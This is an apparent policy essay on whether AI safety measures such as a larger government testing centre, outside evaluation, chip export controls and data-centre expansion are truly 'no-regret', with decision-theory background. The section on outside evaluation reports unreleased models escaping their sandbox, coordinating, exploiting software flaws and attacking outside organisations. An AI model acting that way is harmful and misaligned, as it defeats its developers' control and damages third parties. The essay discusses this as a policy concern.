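Opportunity costs do not reduce a measure's own benefit. Research on climate adaptation raises the more serious possibility that a supposedly no-regret measure could do harm in one of the scenarios it was meant to cover.

*Early VfM Adaptation Toolkit* (Watkiss, Hunt and Savage, 2014), written for the British government's development department, sets out the usual case for such measures. Poor countries already suffer heavily from droughts, floods and storms, a problem Watkiss and colleagues call the "adaptation deficit". They report that these events may cost Kenya around 2% of its national income each year. Reducing the deficit brings immediate benefits and, they argue, also makes a country more resilient to future climate change.

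Dilling, Daly and colleagues (2015), in *The dynamics of vulnerability*, dispute the second half of that claim. They reviewed research on natural hazards and climate adaptation, covering more than 150 pieces of literature according to a summary in Nature Climate Change (*Adaptation Policy*, 2015). They argue that measures against today's weather may not be enough to prepare people for a changed climate, and can sometimes leave them more vulnerable. They use "no regrets" in the co-benefit sense.

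The summary gives two examples. Flood defences protected people from ordinary floods but encouraged more people to live on flood plains, so a breach would be a greater catastrophe. In Ghana, workers whose farming and fishing were at risk from climate change began making charcoal for extra income. Over time this damaged the forests, which put their communities at greater risk.

*The Dynamics of Vulnerability and Implications for Climate Change Adaptation*, a 2013 presentation by Dilling, Daly and colleagues, examines how American cities respond to drought. Fifteen of 19 cities encouraged people to save water even outside droughts. Ten cities mentioned lost flexibility as a limitation of their drought responses, even though saving water looks like a clear no-regrets measure. One possible reason is "demand hardening", which means that households that have already stopped wasting water have less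 left to cut in the next drought. Water companies may also lose revenue. The researchers leave open how important demand hardening will become, and they found that the cities were generally satisfied with conservation. They still recommend that well-resourced water systems stop looking for "no regrets" measures and weigh trade-offs instead.

Dilling and colleagues show that such reversals happen, but do not estimate how often. Many of the policies they reviewed did reduce vulnerability to current weather events. A sceptic could also fairly say that flood defences need not fail in this way if the government restricts building behind them. But the no-regret measure would then be flood defences combined with planning rules, and those rules are likely to be less popular.

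The flood-defence problem could also arise in AI, although neither group of researchers discusses this. Suppose a public laboratory tests models well enough to catch today's dangers, and hospitals and power companies come to trust any model that passes. If a later model has a dangerous ability that the tests cannot detect, it will already be in use in far more places than it would have been without the laboratory. In the worked example, A's payoff of 4 in one scenario might then be −1, and A would no longer pass even the status-quo reading. Planners can find such a reversal only by asking how people will change their behaviour once the measure is in place.

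### Replies to the objection

The opportunity-cost objection does not refute the status-quo reading. A has regret in both scenarios of the table, but doing nothing has more (10 and 9), so the objection is no reason to prefer inaction to A. When a legislature is about to do nothing, an adviser can usefully show that A is better than inaction in every scenario. The adviser would be wrong only to use the same argument to rank A above B and C.

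A second reply is that resources are sometimes idle or earmarked. If the legislature has given an agency money that it can spend only on evaluation, the agency's only options are A and nothing, and A has zero regret in both scenarios. The same measure can therefore satisfy the strict reading for the agency and fail it for the legislature, which could have assigned the money differently. The reply also weakens over time, because legislatures rewrite budgets and staff change jobs. Political goodwill is even harder to earmark, because anyone in government can use it up.

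One measure can also make another easier to carry out. Evaluation capacity, for example, might help officials judge when to start emergency measures or help a new institution decide what to regulate. The table underrates A if it leaves these benefits out of A's payoff. Without them, A is never the best choice, but adding only about 0.3 in each scenario would make it the best for some forecasts.

But the same reply can also favor the alternatives to A. Forethought observes that direct work aimed at short timelines builds a research community, which could move on to other problems if timelines turned out to be long. Suppose this benefit raises B's payoff under long timelines from −2 to 1. A would then need a payoff above 5, instead of 4.3, to be the best choice under at least one forecast. Anyone who defends a no-regret measure by its side benefits must also count those of the alternatives.

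### The dispute over minimax regret

Defenders of A can also reject the comparison of expected values, because it requires a probability of short timelines and people who work on AI cannot agree on one. Suppose one official puts the probability at 80% and another puts it at 20%. The first expects 7.6 from B, 4 from A and 1.8 from C. The second expects 7.2 from C, 4 from A and 0.4 from B. Each ranks A second and the other's favourite last. Minimax regret selects A, and neither official has to give up their forecast to use it.

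Anderson and Zachary say the rule also appeals to public bodies, whose decisions can be worth a great deal to individual companies. A clear procedure makes it harder to accuse officials of favouritism. Researchers have proposed the rule, sometimes called "Least Worst Regret", for decisions about flood defences and waste management.

The compromise, A, looks weaker if the two officials can divide the team's work. The mixture of 43% B and 57% C is worth about 4.3 to each official, so both should prefer it to A. They could then agree on a package that gives each side part of what it wants and skip A, which was neither side's first choice.

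Critics object that minimising the largest regret amounts to extreme ambiguity aversion, a dislike of acting on uncertain probabilities. The rule ignores even strong evidence about which scenario is more likely. If every expert put short timelines at 95%, B would have an expected value of 9.4, but minimax regret would still select A. Anderson and Zachary likewise call the focus on the worst outcome an extreme form of risk aversion.

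They also regard the rule's dependence on unchosen options as a weakness, which the table illustrates. Without B, the government can choose only A, C or nothing, and the best payoff under short timelines is A's 4. C's largest regret falls from 10 to 4, while A's is 5, so minimax regret selects C. Adding B switches the choice to A, even though the rule never selects B. The argument for evaluation capacity would thus depend on whether somebody had proposed emergency measures that the government was not going to adopt.

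Anderson and Zachary connect this weakness to a general result. A planner who satisfies certain plausible conditions of rational choice must act as if maximising expected value on some set of probabilities, with values that reflect the planner's attitude to risk. Any rule that doesn't use probabilities breaks at least one of these conditions. Other theorists have replaced some of the conditions with others that lead to minimax regret. The dispute is therefore partly about which conditions a rational planner must satisfy, especially whether options nobody chooses may affect the decision.

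In practice, minimax regret may do only slightly worse than a rule that uses probabilities. Anderson and Zachary simulated choices among three options in two equally likely scenarios, with every cost drawn at random between 0 and 1. Minimax regret led to an average cost of 0.329, compared with 0.343 for a planner who considered only each option's worst cost. By direct calculation, a planner who knew that the scenarios were equally likely and minimised the average cost would average 0.325, so ignoring the probabilities raised the average cost by only about 1%. Minimax regret ought to do worse when some outcomes are catastrophic or one scenario is more likely than the other, and neither was true in this test.

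Clarke argues that expected value is a poor guide to catastrophes. The planner has to multiply a very uncertain loss by a very uncertain probability, so may not know the answer to within a factor of ten. If the possible loss is large enough, acting also has a higher expected value than not acting, however small the chance that it will help. Clarke compares this with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is so great.

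His own rule, which favours action once the possible loss exceeds twice the cost, has the same problem. It would favour acting to prevent a loss three times the cost even if that loss had a one-in-a-million probability and acting had a negative expected value, unless the planner had already excluded that scenario as implausible.

Anderson and Zachary describe a middle course, in which planners agree on a range of probabilities and choose the action whose lowest expected value across that range is highest. Suppose officials with a team that cannot be split agree only that the probability of short timelines is between 40% and 60%. The lowest expected value in this range is 4 for A, 2.8 for B and 3.6 for C, so they should choose A. If they agree instead that the probability is between 60% and 90%, B's lowest value is 5.2 and they should choose B. Officials would not need a single forecast, but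 they would have to discuss probabilities, which they can avoid by calling an action no-regret.

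## What do the recommended AI measures cost, and who disputes them?

The worked example used invented payoffs, and nobody has real ones. But one can still ask what any real measure costs, who pays, what else the effort could have achieved, in which scenario the measure would do harm, and who disputes it. The answers differ widely for four measures on the no-regret and low-regret lists: a larger budget for the US government's AI testing centre, evaluation of models by outside organisations, export controls on AI chips, and support for power supply and data centres.

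### A larger government testing centre

*What Will It Cost for the US to Be Ready* (2026), by Jonah Weinbaum and Arthur Tellis of the Institute for Progress, estimates that CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates AI models, would have to spend $84 million or more each year to carry out the tasks the AI Action Plan gives it. CAISI has about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. A minimal version of CAISI would cost $26 million and could run basic tests on new models, but would have little capacity to work with companies or other governments. The administration has asked for $27 million for 2027. It drew up that request before the release of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, which were much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own.

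Most of the $84 million would pay for staff. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to have 184 staff, and Weinbaum and Tellis allow about $350,000 for each, including a salary of $195,200. That comes to roughly $65 million. Adding their 10% for other overheads, then 10% for outside contracts and 8% for computing, brings the total to about $84 million.

Hiring specialists may be harder than finding the money. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing that experts in testing AI could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The $84 million also excludes the loss to a company's safety team or an independent testing group if CAISI hired one of its specialists.

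Weinbaum and Tellis point out that $84 million is about the price of one F-35 fighter jet. They also calculate that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it spent the same share of its government budget on testing AI as Britain does. Both comparisons make the sum look small without showing what the government would give up, since nobody is proposing to buy one fewer jet. Their advice in case Congress does not act involves a more realistic trade-off. The Commerce Department could move money within the $1.1 billion research account of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI. About 70% of that account is flexible, so raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take roughly 9% of the flexible part. The cost would fall on NIST's other laboratories, or on taxpayers if Congress voted new money.

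The funding has supporters in both parties. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of a bill to establish CAISI in law, thinks it needs closer to $100 million a year. He withdrew an amendment for that amount, which the senior Democrat on the House science committee said she would have backed, and the bill stayed at $20 million. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) that House Republicans hoped in late November to pass a version worth $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 before the new Congress sits in January. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), in City Journal, a magazine published by a free-market think tank, also favours more capacity.

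There is less agreement about who should control CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into his job in April 2026, and stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments in June. By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent head. In *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the administration could alter or suppress findings to suit the AI industry. Others think working closely with the White House could bring the centre more prominence and money.

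The Institute for Progress recommends giving CAISI a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, which is similar to the arrangement these critics fear. There is a good reason for this, since CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the government's decision to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to Transformer. But an official who receives findings directly can also put pressure on the people who write them. The institute would also let CAISI sign contracts with AI companies, for example to subsidise computing for their safety teams. This would give CAISI a financial relationship with the firms it assesses.

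Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has a more general doubt about measures that expand what governments can do. He discussed it in the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. *Quotes*, a compilation of recent discussions about how AI safety work can backfire, includes his remark that giving a government an option is "not a neutral intervention". Nobody knows who will be in power later or whether they will share the goals of the people who created the option.

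The harm from a larger CAISI therefore depends less on when powerful AI arrives than on who is governing at the time. If the centre published nothing and nobody listened to it, the government would waste the centre's budget and its staff's time. If officials pressed it to approve a dangerous model, that could be worse than having no centre, because others might rely on the approval. Doing nothing can also do harm. Weinbaum and Tellis describe how the White House hastily assembled a task force after the release of Mythos, and how the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still lacked access to the model weeks later.

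### Outside evaluation and the 2026 incidents

In third-party evaluation, independent groups such as METR and Apollo test a developer's models. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to organise a network of these groups. The public cost could be small, since Weinbaum and Tellis's budget leaves about $7 million a year for all outside contracts and grants. Companies also have to give the evaluators access and staff time.

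Some evidence suggests that outsiders find problems. Transformer reports that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that is independent of the companies whose models it tests. Neither lists any found by CAISI, which has far less money than the British institute and less than a third of its staff.

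But testing can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of the isolated environment where the company was running them. According to the Institute for Progress, copies of the models found ways to communicate, exploited flaws in software they shared, took control of an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside organisations. One was Hugging Face, which provides open-source tools for machine learning. Anthropic and the British institute have since reported similar but less complex incidents.

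OpenAI's models escaped during the company's own training and testing, so that incident is not evidence against outside evaluation in particular, and it is arguably a reason for more outside scrutiny. The Institute for Progress notes that neither California's nor New York's AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. The British institute's incident is more relevant to outside evaluation, because it shows that an outside evaluator can have the same problem.

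Poor isolation is a fault of execution that better facilities could reduce. The Institute for Progress recommends a highly secure government data centre where evaluators could test models with less risk of the models escaping. It cites RAND's estimate that a proof of concept would cost $37–50 million and an enterprise-scale version $277–345 million. If safe testing requires the larger facility, building it alone would cost three to four times CAISI's proposed annual budget, and an estimate that counts only the evaluators' contracts is much too low.

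Other faults would remain even with better facilities. Evaluators have to let a model attempt a cyberattack to find out whether it can carry one out, so isolation can lower the risk but not remove it. The companies can also limit evaluators' access or stop using them, the Associated Press observes, even though the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have promoted independent evaluation. A draft bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would require the largest developers to have a licensed auditor, but Transformer notes that it would not make them follow the auditor's recommendations.

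A model can also pass a test for the wrong reasons. Sayash Kapoor, who researches agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that earlier methods would check only whether an AI agent had booked the right flight. An evaluator who does not inspect every step could miss a serious mistake. This is another fault in how tests are carried out, because evaluators can inspect the steps if they have the time and the records.

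Wei Dai, one of the people included in *Quotes*, raises an objection that would apply even to perfect tests. He distinguishes safety problems that company leaders and officials can easily understand from problems they are likely to overlook. Leaders may hold a model back while a problem they understand remains unsolved. Solving that problem leads them to release the model sooner, which leaves less time for the problems nobody in charge has noticed. A good test result could have the same effect, because it removes a visible reason to wait.

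The seriousness of Dai's objection depends on what companies would do without the test. If they would release the model anyway, testing cannot hasten the release and may reveal a flaw. This is close to the present situation in the United States, where the administration has asked companies to police themselves and has not said how it will monitor them. Dai's objection would be stronger if the law required models to pass a test before release, because a pass would then allow the release of a model that officials would otherwise have blocked.

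The dispute about evaluation is mostly over who should do it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that independent checks weaken if companies police their own models and the government's role stays unclear. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked what role government testing would have if companies hire evaluators themselves. Government testing and outside evaluation may therefore compete for influence as well as for specialists, unless CAISI coordinates the outside groups as the Institute for Progress proposes.

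### Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment

Export controls are cheap for the government to run. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them along with its other duties, would receive $414.2 million under the bill summarised in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Most of the economic cost falls on companies that lose sales. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments to China of the H200, one of its powerful AI chips.

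How much chipmakers would lose from a ban on sales to China depends on how scarce chips are. The Institute for Progress argues that supply is so limited that every chip sold to China is one an American organisation cannot use. If so, a ban mainly changes who buys the chips, and chipmakers lose little. They would lose more once they could make enough chips for everyone.

The main argument for export controls is that they extend the American lead over China. The Institute for Progress credits them with the present lead of about eight months, because they leave the United States with roughly ten times China's AI computing power. Tighter controls could raise that ratio to well over a hundred, but the institute expects this to add only several months to the lead. It expects about seven more months from stopping "adversarial distillation", in which Chinese companies train their models on the outputs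 of American ones. The seven-month figure is an estimate from the US industry, which would benefit from government help against Chinese rivals. The institute's best case, a lead of more than two years, therefore depends on much more than export controls.

Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* argues that two countries only months apart are effectively level, and that how fast each is advancing matters just as much. If China is moving faster, today's lead will shrink. Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* reports a 2.7% gap between the best American and Chinese models. This figure measures performance rather than time, so it is compatible with the eight-month estimate, but it shows how small the lead can look on another measure.

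Even a few months can be useful for repairing vulnerable software. The Institute for Progress expected Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026, and calculated that the United States therefore had about four months to make these repairs. The benefit is lost if companies use those months to speed up automated research instead.

Critics also argue that export controls encourage China to make its own chips. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia buys from a domestic manufacturer instead, which can use the revenue to develop better chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that China is pursuing every layer of AI development, from chips to applications (Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). This fits the critics' argument, but China might have the same ambition without the controls.

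The Institute for Progress replies that even China's limited chip production has relied on American and allied equipment. It credits the existing equipment controls with giving the United States 50 to 100 times China's capacity to produce AI computing power. Banning chip sales while leaving equipment sales open would therefore be the riskiest policy, because Chinese manufacturers would gain both the customers and the means to supply them. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would extend the equipment controls. It would require the administration to negotiate with allied governments or impose controls alone, so foreign equipment makers would bear some of the cost.

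Some of the controls' weaknesses come from enforcement. The institute says America's advantage in access to computing is much smaller than its advantage in production because China obtains chips through approved sales, smuggling, foreign factories and rented cloud computing. The White House claims that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule in November 2026 to address the cloud rental loophole.

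The risk of conflict is harder to reduce through better enforcement. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China because AI could soon alter the balance of power between nations. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting its Chinese competitors. But if its forecast is right, the Chinese government has a strong reason to treat the loss of advanced chips as a threat. The controls could then be most provocative if powerful AI arrives soon, which is when their supporters consider them most valuable.

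Chan testified that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a powerful tool rather than to reach AGI. If he is right, American companies might be able to slow their riskiest research without a much larger lead, which would weaken the safety argument for the controls. Supporters of the controls can reply that intentions change, and that a lead gives the United States more leverage in its talks with China about AI risk.

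American politicians disagree about export controls less than these arguments might suggest. In November, the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. But Nvidia's chief executive had lobbied for months in 2025 before the administration agreed to let the company sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Whether the controls satisfy the consensus reading depends on whether chip companies and China count as main parties to the debate.

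### Electricity and data centres

Expanding the power supply involves much larger sums. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to expand a federal programme that has $2.5 billion for electricity transmission. It also proposes a fund, paid for by data-centre developers, that could raise an estimated $15–25 billion over five years. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research group, projects that data centres could use 9–17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4–5% in 2024.

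The institute wants developers to pay for most of this. Developers would provide or buy new generation, pay for grid upgrades, and make long-term commitments so that other customers do not pay for unused equipment. The proposed fund would also insure customers in case a developer never builds the data centre a utility has prepared for. Without such rules, households could face higher bills if a forecast turns out to be wrong.

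One argument for expansion is that a shortage of power could erase the American lead in computing. China generated as much electricity as the United States in 2010 and more than twice as much in 2025. Another argument is that data centres allow more people to use existing AI. That benefit would not depend on a race with China and would continue if AI progress stopped. Better electricity transmission would also help homes and factories if demand from AI fell.

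Timing weakens the first argument. New transmission lines take about ten years on average to plan, approve and build, according to a Department of Energy review that the Institute for Progress cites. A line begun now would not help maintain the American lead if very powerful AI arrived within a few years. The institute also recommends faster connections to the existing grid, which could help sooner.

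Opposition to data centres grew quickly in 2026. The Institute for Progress reports a Gallup poll in which a large majority of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area. Local opponents and officials blocked or delayed dozens of projects in the first three months of the year. New York paused permits for the largest new data centres, Texas halted new grid approvals pending an audit, and fourteen states were considering statewide moratoria. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that in November voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress.

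Some of this opposition concerns local costs, which governments can reduce or compensate for. The Institute for Progress proposes creating special zones only in communities that agree to them. Developers there would get faster permits, and residents would get legally guaranteed benefits, such as direct payments or money for schools. In November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that combines changes to the permit system with protection for electricity customers. These proposals would change who pays, not just how the measures are presented.

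Paying residents to accept a data centre would not address the objection that more data centres will speed up the development of dangerous AI. It would make this problem worse, because developers could build more of them. Local opponents of data centres can also hold this objection. William Lawrence, a Democrat elected to the House in November, centred his campaign on opposing local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development.

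The Institute for Progress reports that leading AI companies now use more of their computing power to develop new models than to serve the public, which strengthens this objection. If that remains true, much of any new capacity will go towards faster development rather than wider use. Building a data centre does not require a company to move computing power away from its riskiest research. A law that reserved subsidised capacity for public use might reduce the problem, but officials would have to check how companies used that capacity.

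### Does possible harm make a measure a bad bet?

Karnofsky thinks this kind of uncertainty affects nearly all work on AI safety. He has said that people will always be prone to overestimate how robustly good their actions are, and that he tends to consider the odds of doing good rather than harm worse than 51 to 49. He expects those odds to look closer to even as people learn about more considerations. He still regards AI safety as valuable and continues to work on it.

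*Quotes* gives an example of how safety work can backfire: research into whether an AI system is scheming against its users. A promising technique might displace a better one and then fail, or make people think they have solved the problem. Safety work can also backfire in other ways. Campaigners may turn people against their cause. Research that makes models safer may also make them more useful, which could speed up their development. Concern about safety contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are now among the companies driving AI progress. Methods for controlling AI could also help a small group of people seize power, or harm the AI systems themselves if those systems turn out to have interests that matter.

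Reducing one of these harms often increases another. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, says in *Quotes* that fewer AI developers might find it easier to coordinate and might be easier to regulate. But this would also leave a very powerful technology in few hands, which she thinks has usually ended badly. A government that restricts AI to a few trusted companies therefore reduces one danger but increases another. Which danger matters more depends on how likely each is. Toner's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, says well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2.

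The natural reply is that a measure can do harm in some scenarios and still be a good bet. Suppose a measure has a 51% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 49% chance of doing some harm. If the harm is also 100 units, the expected gain is only 2 units, and a small error in the probabilities could turn it into a loss. If the harm is 10 units, the expected gain is about 46 units, and the measure is better than doing nothing unless harm is at least ten times as likely as benefit.

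This reply works well for measures whose worst effects are limited. A larger CAISI and well-isolated outside tests probably qualify, if people do not rely heavily on a false approval. The reply is weaker for export controls and data centres, because a war or a faster race to dangerous AI could do as much harm as these measures might do good. They may still be good bets, but their supporters have to argue about how likely each outcome is rather than just call them no-regret.

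*Quotes* expresses doubt that anyone can weigh these effects precisely enough to say whether an intervention is good on balance without making an arbitrary choice. This is a problem both for anyone who confidently recommends a measure and for anyone who recommends doing nothing, since the effects of leaving AI companies alone are just as hard to weigh.

None of the four measures satisfies the strict reading, because in some scenario a different use of the same specialists, money or political support would do more good. They do much better or worse on the weaker readings:

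| Measure | Status-quo | Co-benefit | Consensus | Low-regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger CAISI budget | Only if its findings stay independent | Probably, because it would help agencies choose and use AI | Broad support for the money, but not for White House control | Yes, though hiring may take specialists from similar work |
| Outside evaluation | Only with secure isolation and no false confidence in the results | Partly, because it finds flaws in products already in use | Broad support in principle, but dispute over voluntary testing | Yes, if secure facilities are available |
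| Export controls | No, because they could provoke conflict or give companies time to speed up | Only for people who value a lead over China in itself | Support from both parties' House leaders, but not from Nvidia | No |
| Electricity and data centres | No, for people who think faster development is dangerous | Yes for the grid, uncertain for data centres | No | No |

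## Does the search for uncontroversial measures make strategy timid?

Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who praised the Institute for Progress's list, has argued for keeping to safe measures but has also doubted that they are enough. In June 2024 he looked back at OpenAI's decision in 2019, when he worked there, to withhold the full version of its language model GPT-2 in case people misused it. He now thought it better to advocate a couple of ideas that seemed "robustly good in all futures" than to bet on ideas designed for one particular future. In *GPT-2 five years later*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes Clark's comparison with financial trading, where an investor can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong. Willison adds that anyone could by then train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

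Clark's other reason was that he thought proposals built around extreme risks tend to give a regulator a lot of authority, which governments rarely hand back. This made him wary of licences to develop AI, restrictions on open models, a worldwide halt and new bureaucracies. He also thought that many safety advocates underestimated how unpopular these ideas were and how hard people would fight them. The idea he still trusted was that governments should monitor what AI can do and how it affects society.

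Nine months later, Clark, in *What if the timelines are correct?*, listed four "no regret" actions that he considered useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040:

- building up outside organisations that measure and evaluate AI;
- encouraging governments to monitor AI's effects on the economy;
- investing in chip manufacturing and electricity generation;
- improving security at the leading AI developers.

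But he had begun to worry that powerful systems might arrive in late 2026 or 2027, and he thought the four actions would "almost certainly not" be sufficient in that case. He named three measures that might make sense under very short timelines, but that people would probably regret if the forecast was wrong.

One option was to increase security at AI companies so much that working there became extremely unpleasant. This would make theft and sabotage less likely, but over a long period it would slow technological progress, and companies might abandon the precautions as too onerous. Another was to require third-party testing of models before release. Clark called this "extremely costly" because it would add friction to development and could provoke a backlash like the one against SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The last was to publicise specific misuses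 of AI loudly, perhaps by demonstrating them. If the dangers then failed to appear, policymakers would be slower to believe the next warning, and a demonstration might also inspire someone to copy it.

Better security and outside evaluation appear on both of Clark's lists, the no-regret actions and the regretful ones. Security becomes regretful when it makes employees miserable, and outside evaluation does when the law requires it. The most concrete form of the timidity objection is that a government that took only the no-regret actions could end up with capable evaluators but no company obliged to let them in. Clark did not recommend the regretful measures, but he asked for a more open discussion of the trade-offs.

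### What became of mandatory testing

Mandatory testing is the best of the three measures for checking the objection, because so much happened to it over the next eighteen months.

Anthropic at first supported a milder bill, California's SB 53, which it backed in September 2025. The bill required large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that the company had reflected on the failure of SB 1047. That autumn, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a much stronger bill, which Congress did not pass. It would have required developers to take part in a government testing programme before deploying an advanced model. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* gives the penalty for refusing as at least $1 million a day.

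In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the most powerful models should have to be tested by a qualified third party for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also wrote that the government should be able to block a model that failed. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance.

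The Advanced AI Framework, the detailed proposal that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay, is milder than the essay suggests. Developers would run the tests themselves. Within six months of the law's enactment, they would also have to engage an independent evaluator "regularly". The evaluator would examine the models, read the unredacted version of the company's latest risk report, and publish a review saying whether it disagreed with the report's main claims. The framework does not require developers to wait for this review before each release. Its options for blocking dangerous models include fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company corrects a violation, and limits on models already in use. It suggests that policymakers could begin with a lighter approach.

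The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models, though the audits the firm describes are narrower than that suggests. From January 2028, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must hire an auditor every year to check that it complies with the framework requirements. An auditor could therefore give a clean report to a company whose model is dangerous, if the company had followed its procedures. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audit requirement covers only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the larger penalty is less than 0.6% of their revenue for a year.

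In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators embedded in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. The companies can withdraw these promises.

The following month Anthropic took a draft bill to Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, reports that registered evaluators would periodically assess each company and its models, and would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about any imminent danger. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model, but only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. These grounds do not include automated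 research, the fourth danger in the June framework.

| Measure | Who examines what | When | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark's "regretful" measure, March 2025 | Third parties test models | Before release | Clark left this open |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Developers test; an outside evaluator examines the models and the risk report | Regularly | Fines, or limits on new and existing models |
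| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026 | An outside auditor checks compliance with framework rules | Yearly from 2028 | Penalties of up to $3 million |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges, September 2026 | Outside evaluators work within the companies | No legal timetable | No legal consequence |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Registered evaluators assess companies and models | Periodically | A judge can suspend the model |

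None of these requires quite what Clark described. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, may come closer. It was introduced in July 2026 with a testing requirement for large developers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act*. Charlie Bullock, whose "radical optionality" proposal favours building capacity before regulating, called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the draft would also override some state rules, including those on third-party audits. In June, Anthropic wrote that Congress should override state laws only if the federal regime was at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. A company spokesperson said the draft bill represents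 the framework's proposals, according to *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times.

### Did the measure change, or only its acceptability?

People who waited until 2026 to propose mandatory testing were prudent if it was a bad idea in 2025 and had since become a good one, but timid if it was equally good in both years and had only become easier to propose.

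Amodei gives both explanations. On the value of early legislation, he writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a law might have created useless paperwork while missing the real dangers. On acceptability, he says that policymakers were hard to interest in anything beyond a hands-off approach, so advocates including Anthropic concentrated on transparency laws, export controls and data about jobs. "These are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible," he writes. This second explanation concedes much of what the timidity objection alleges.

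The skill of Anthropic's Mythos model at cyberattacks made one of the risks specific enough to test for. The model also changed opinion in Washington. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" there after April 2026, most visibly among senior Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing such concerns.

The practical obstacles changed much less. Testing still adds friction to development, a drawback Clark stressed, and there are still too few people to do it. Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluators "does not yet exist". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticizes a framework OpenAI published that June for depending on assessor institutions that have yet to be built. Building them was the first item on Clark's no-regret list fifteen months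 earlier. He had picked a measure that the more ambitious policy would need, but wide agreement that it was useful had not been enough to get it finished.

SB 1047 would also have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, beginning in 2026, but the governor vetoed it. Illinois legislators passed a bill with the same requirement by 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026). The annual audit had hardly changed in two years, which suggests that the bills fared differently mostly because the audit had become more acceptable. The comparison is only partial, since SB 1047 included other duties that its opponents disliked, such as being able to shut a model down.

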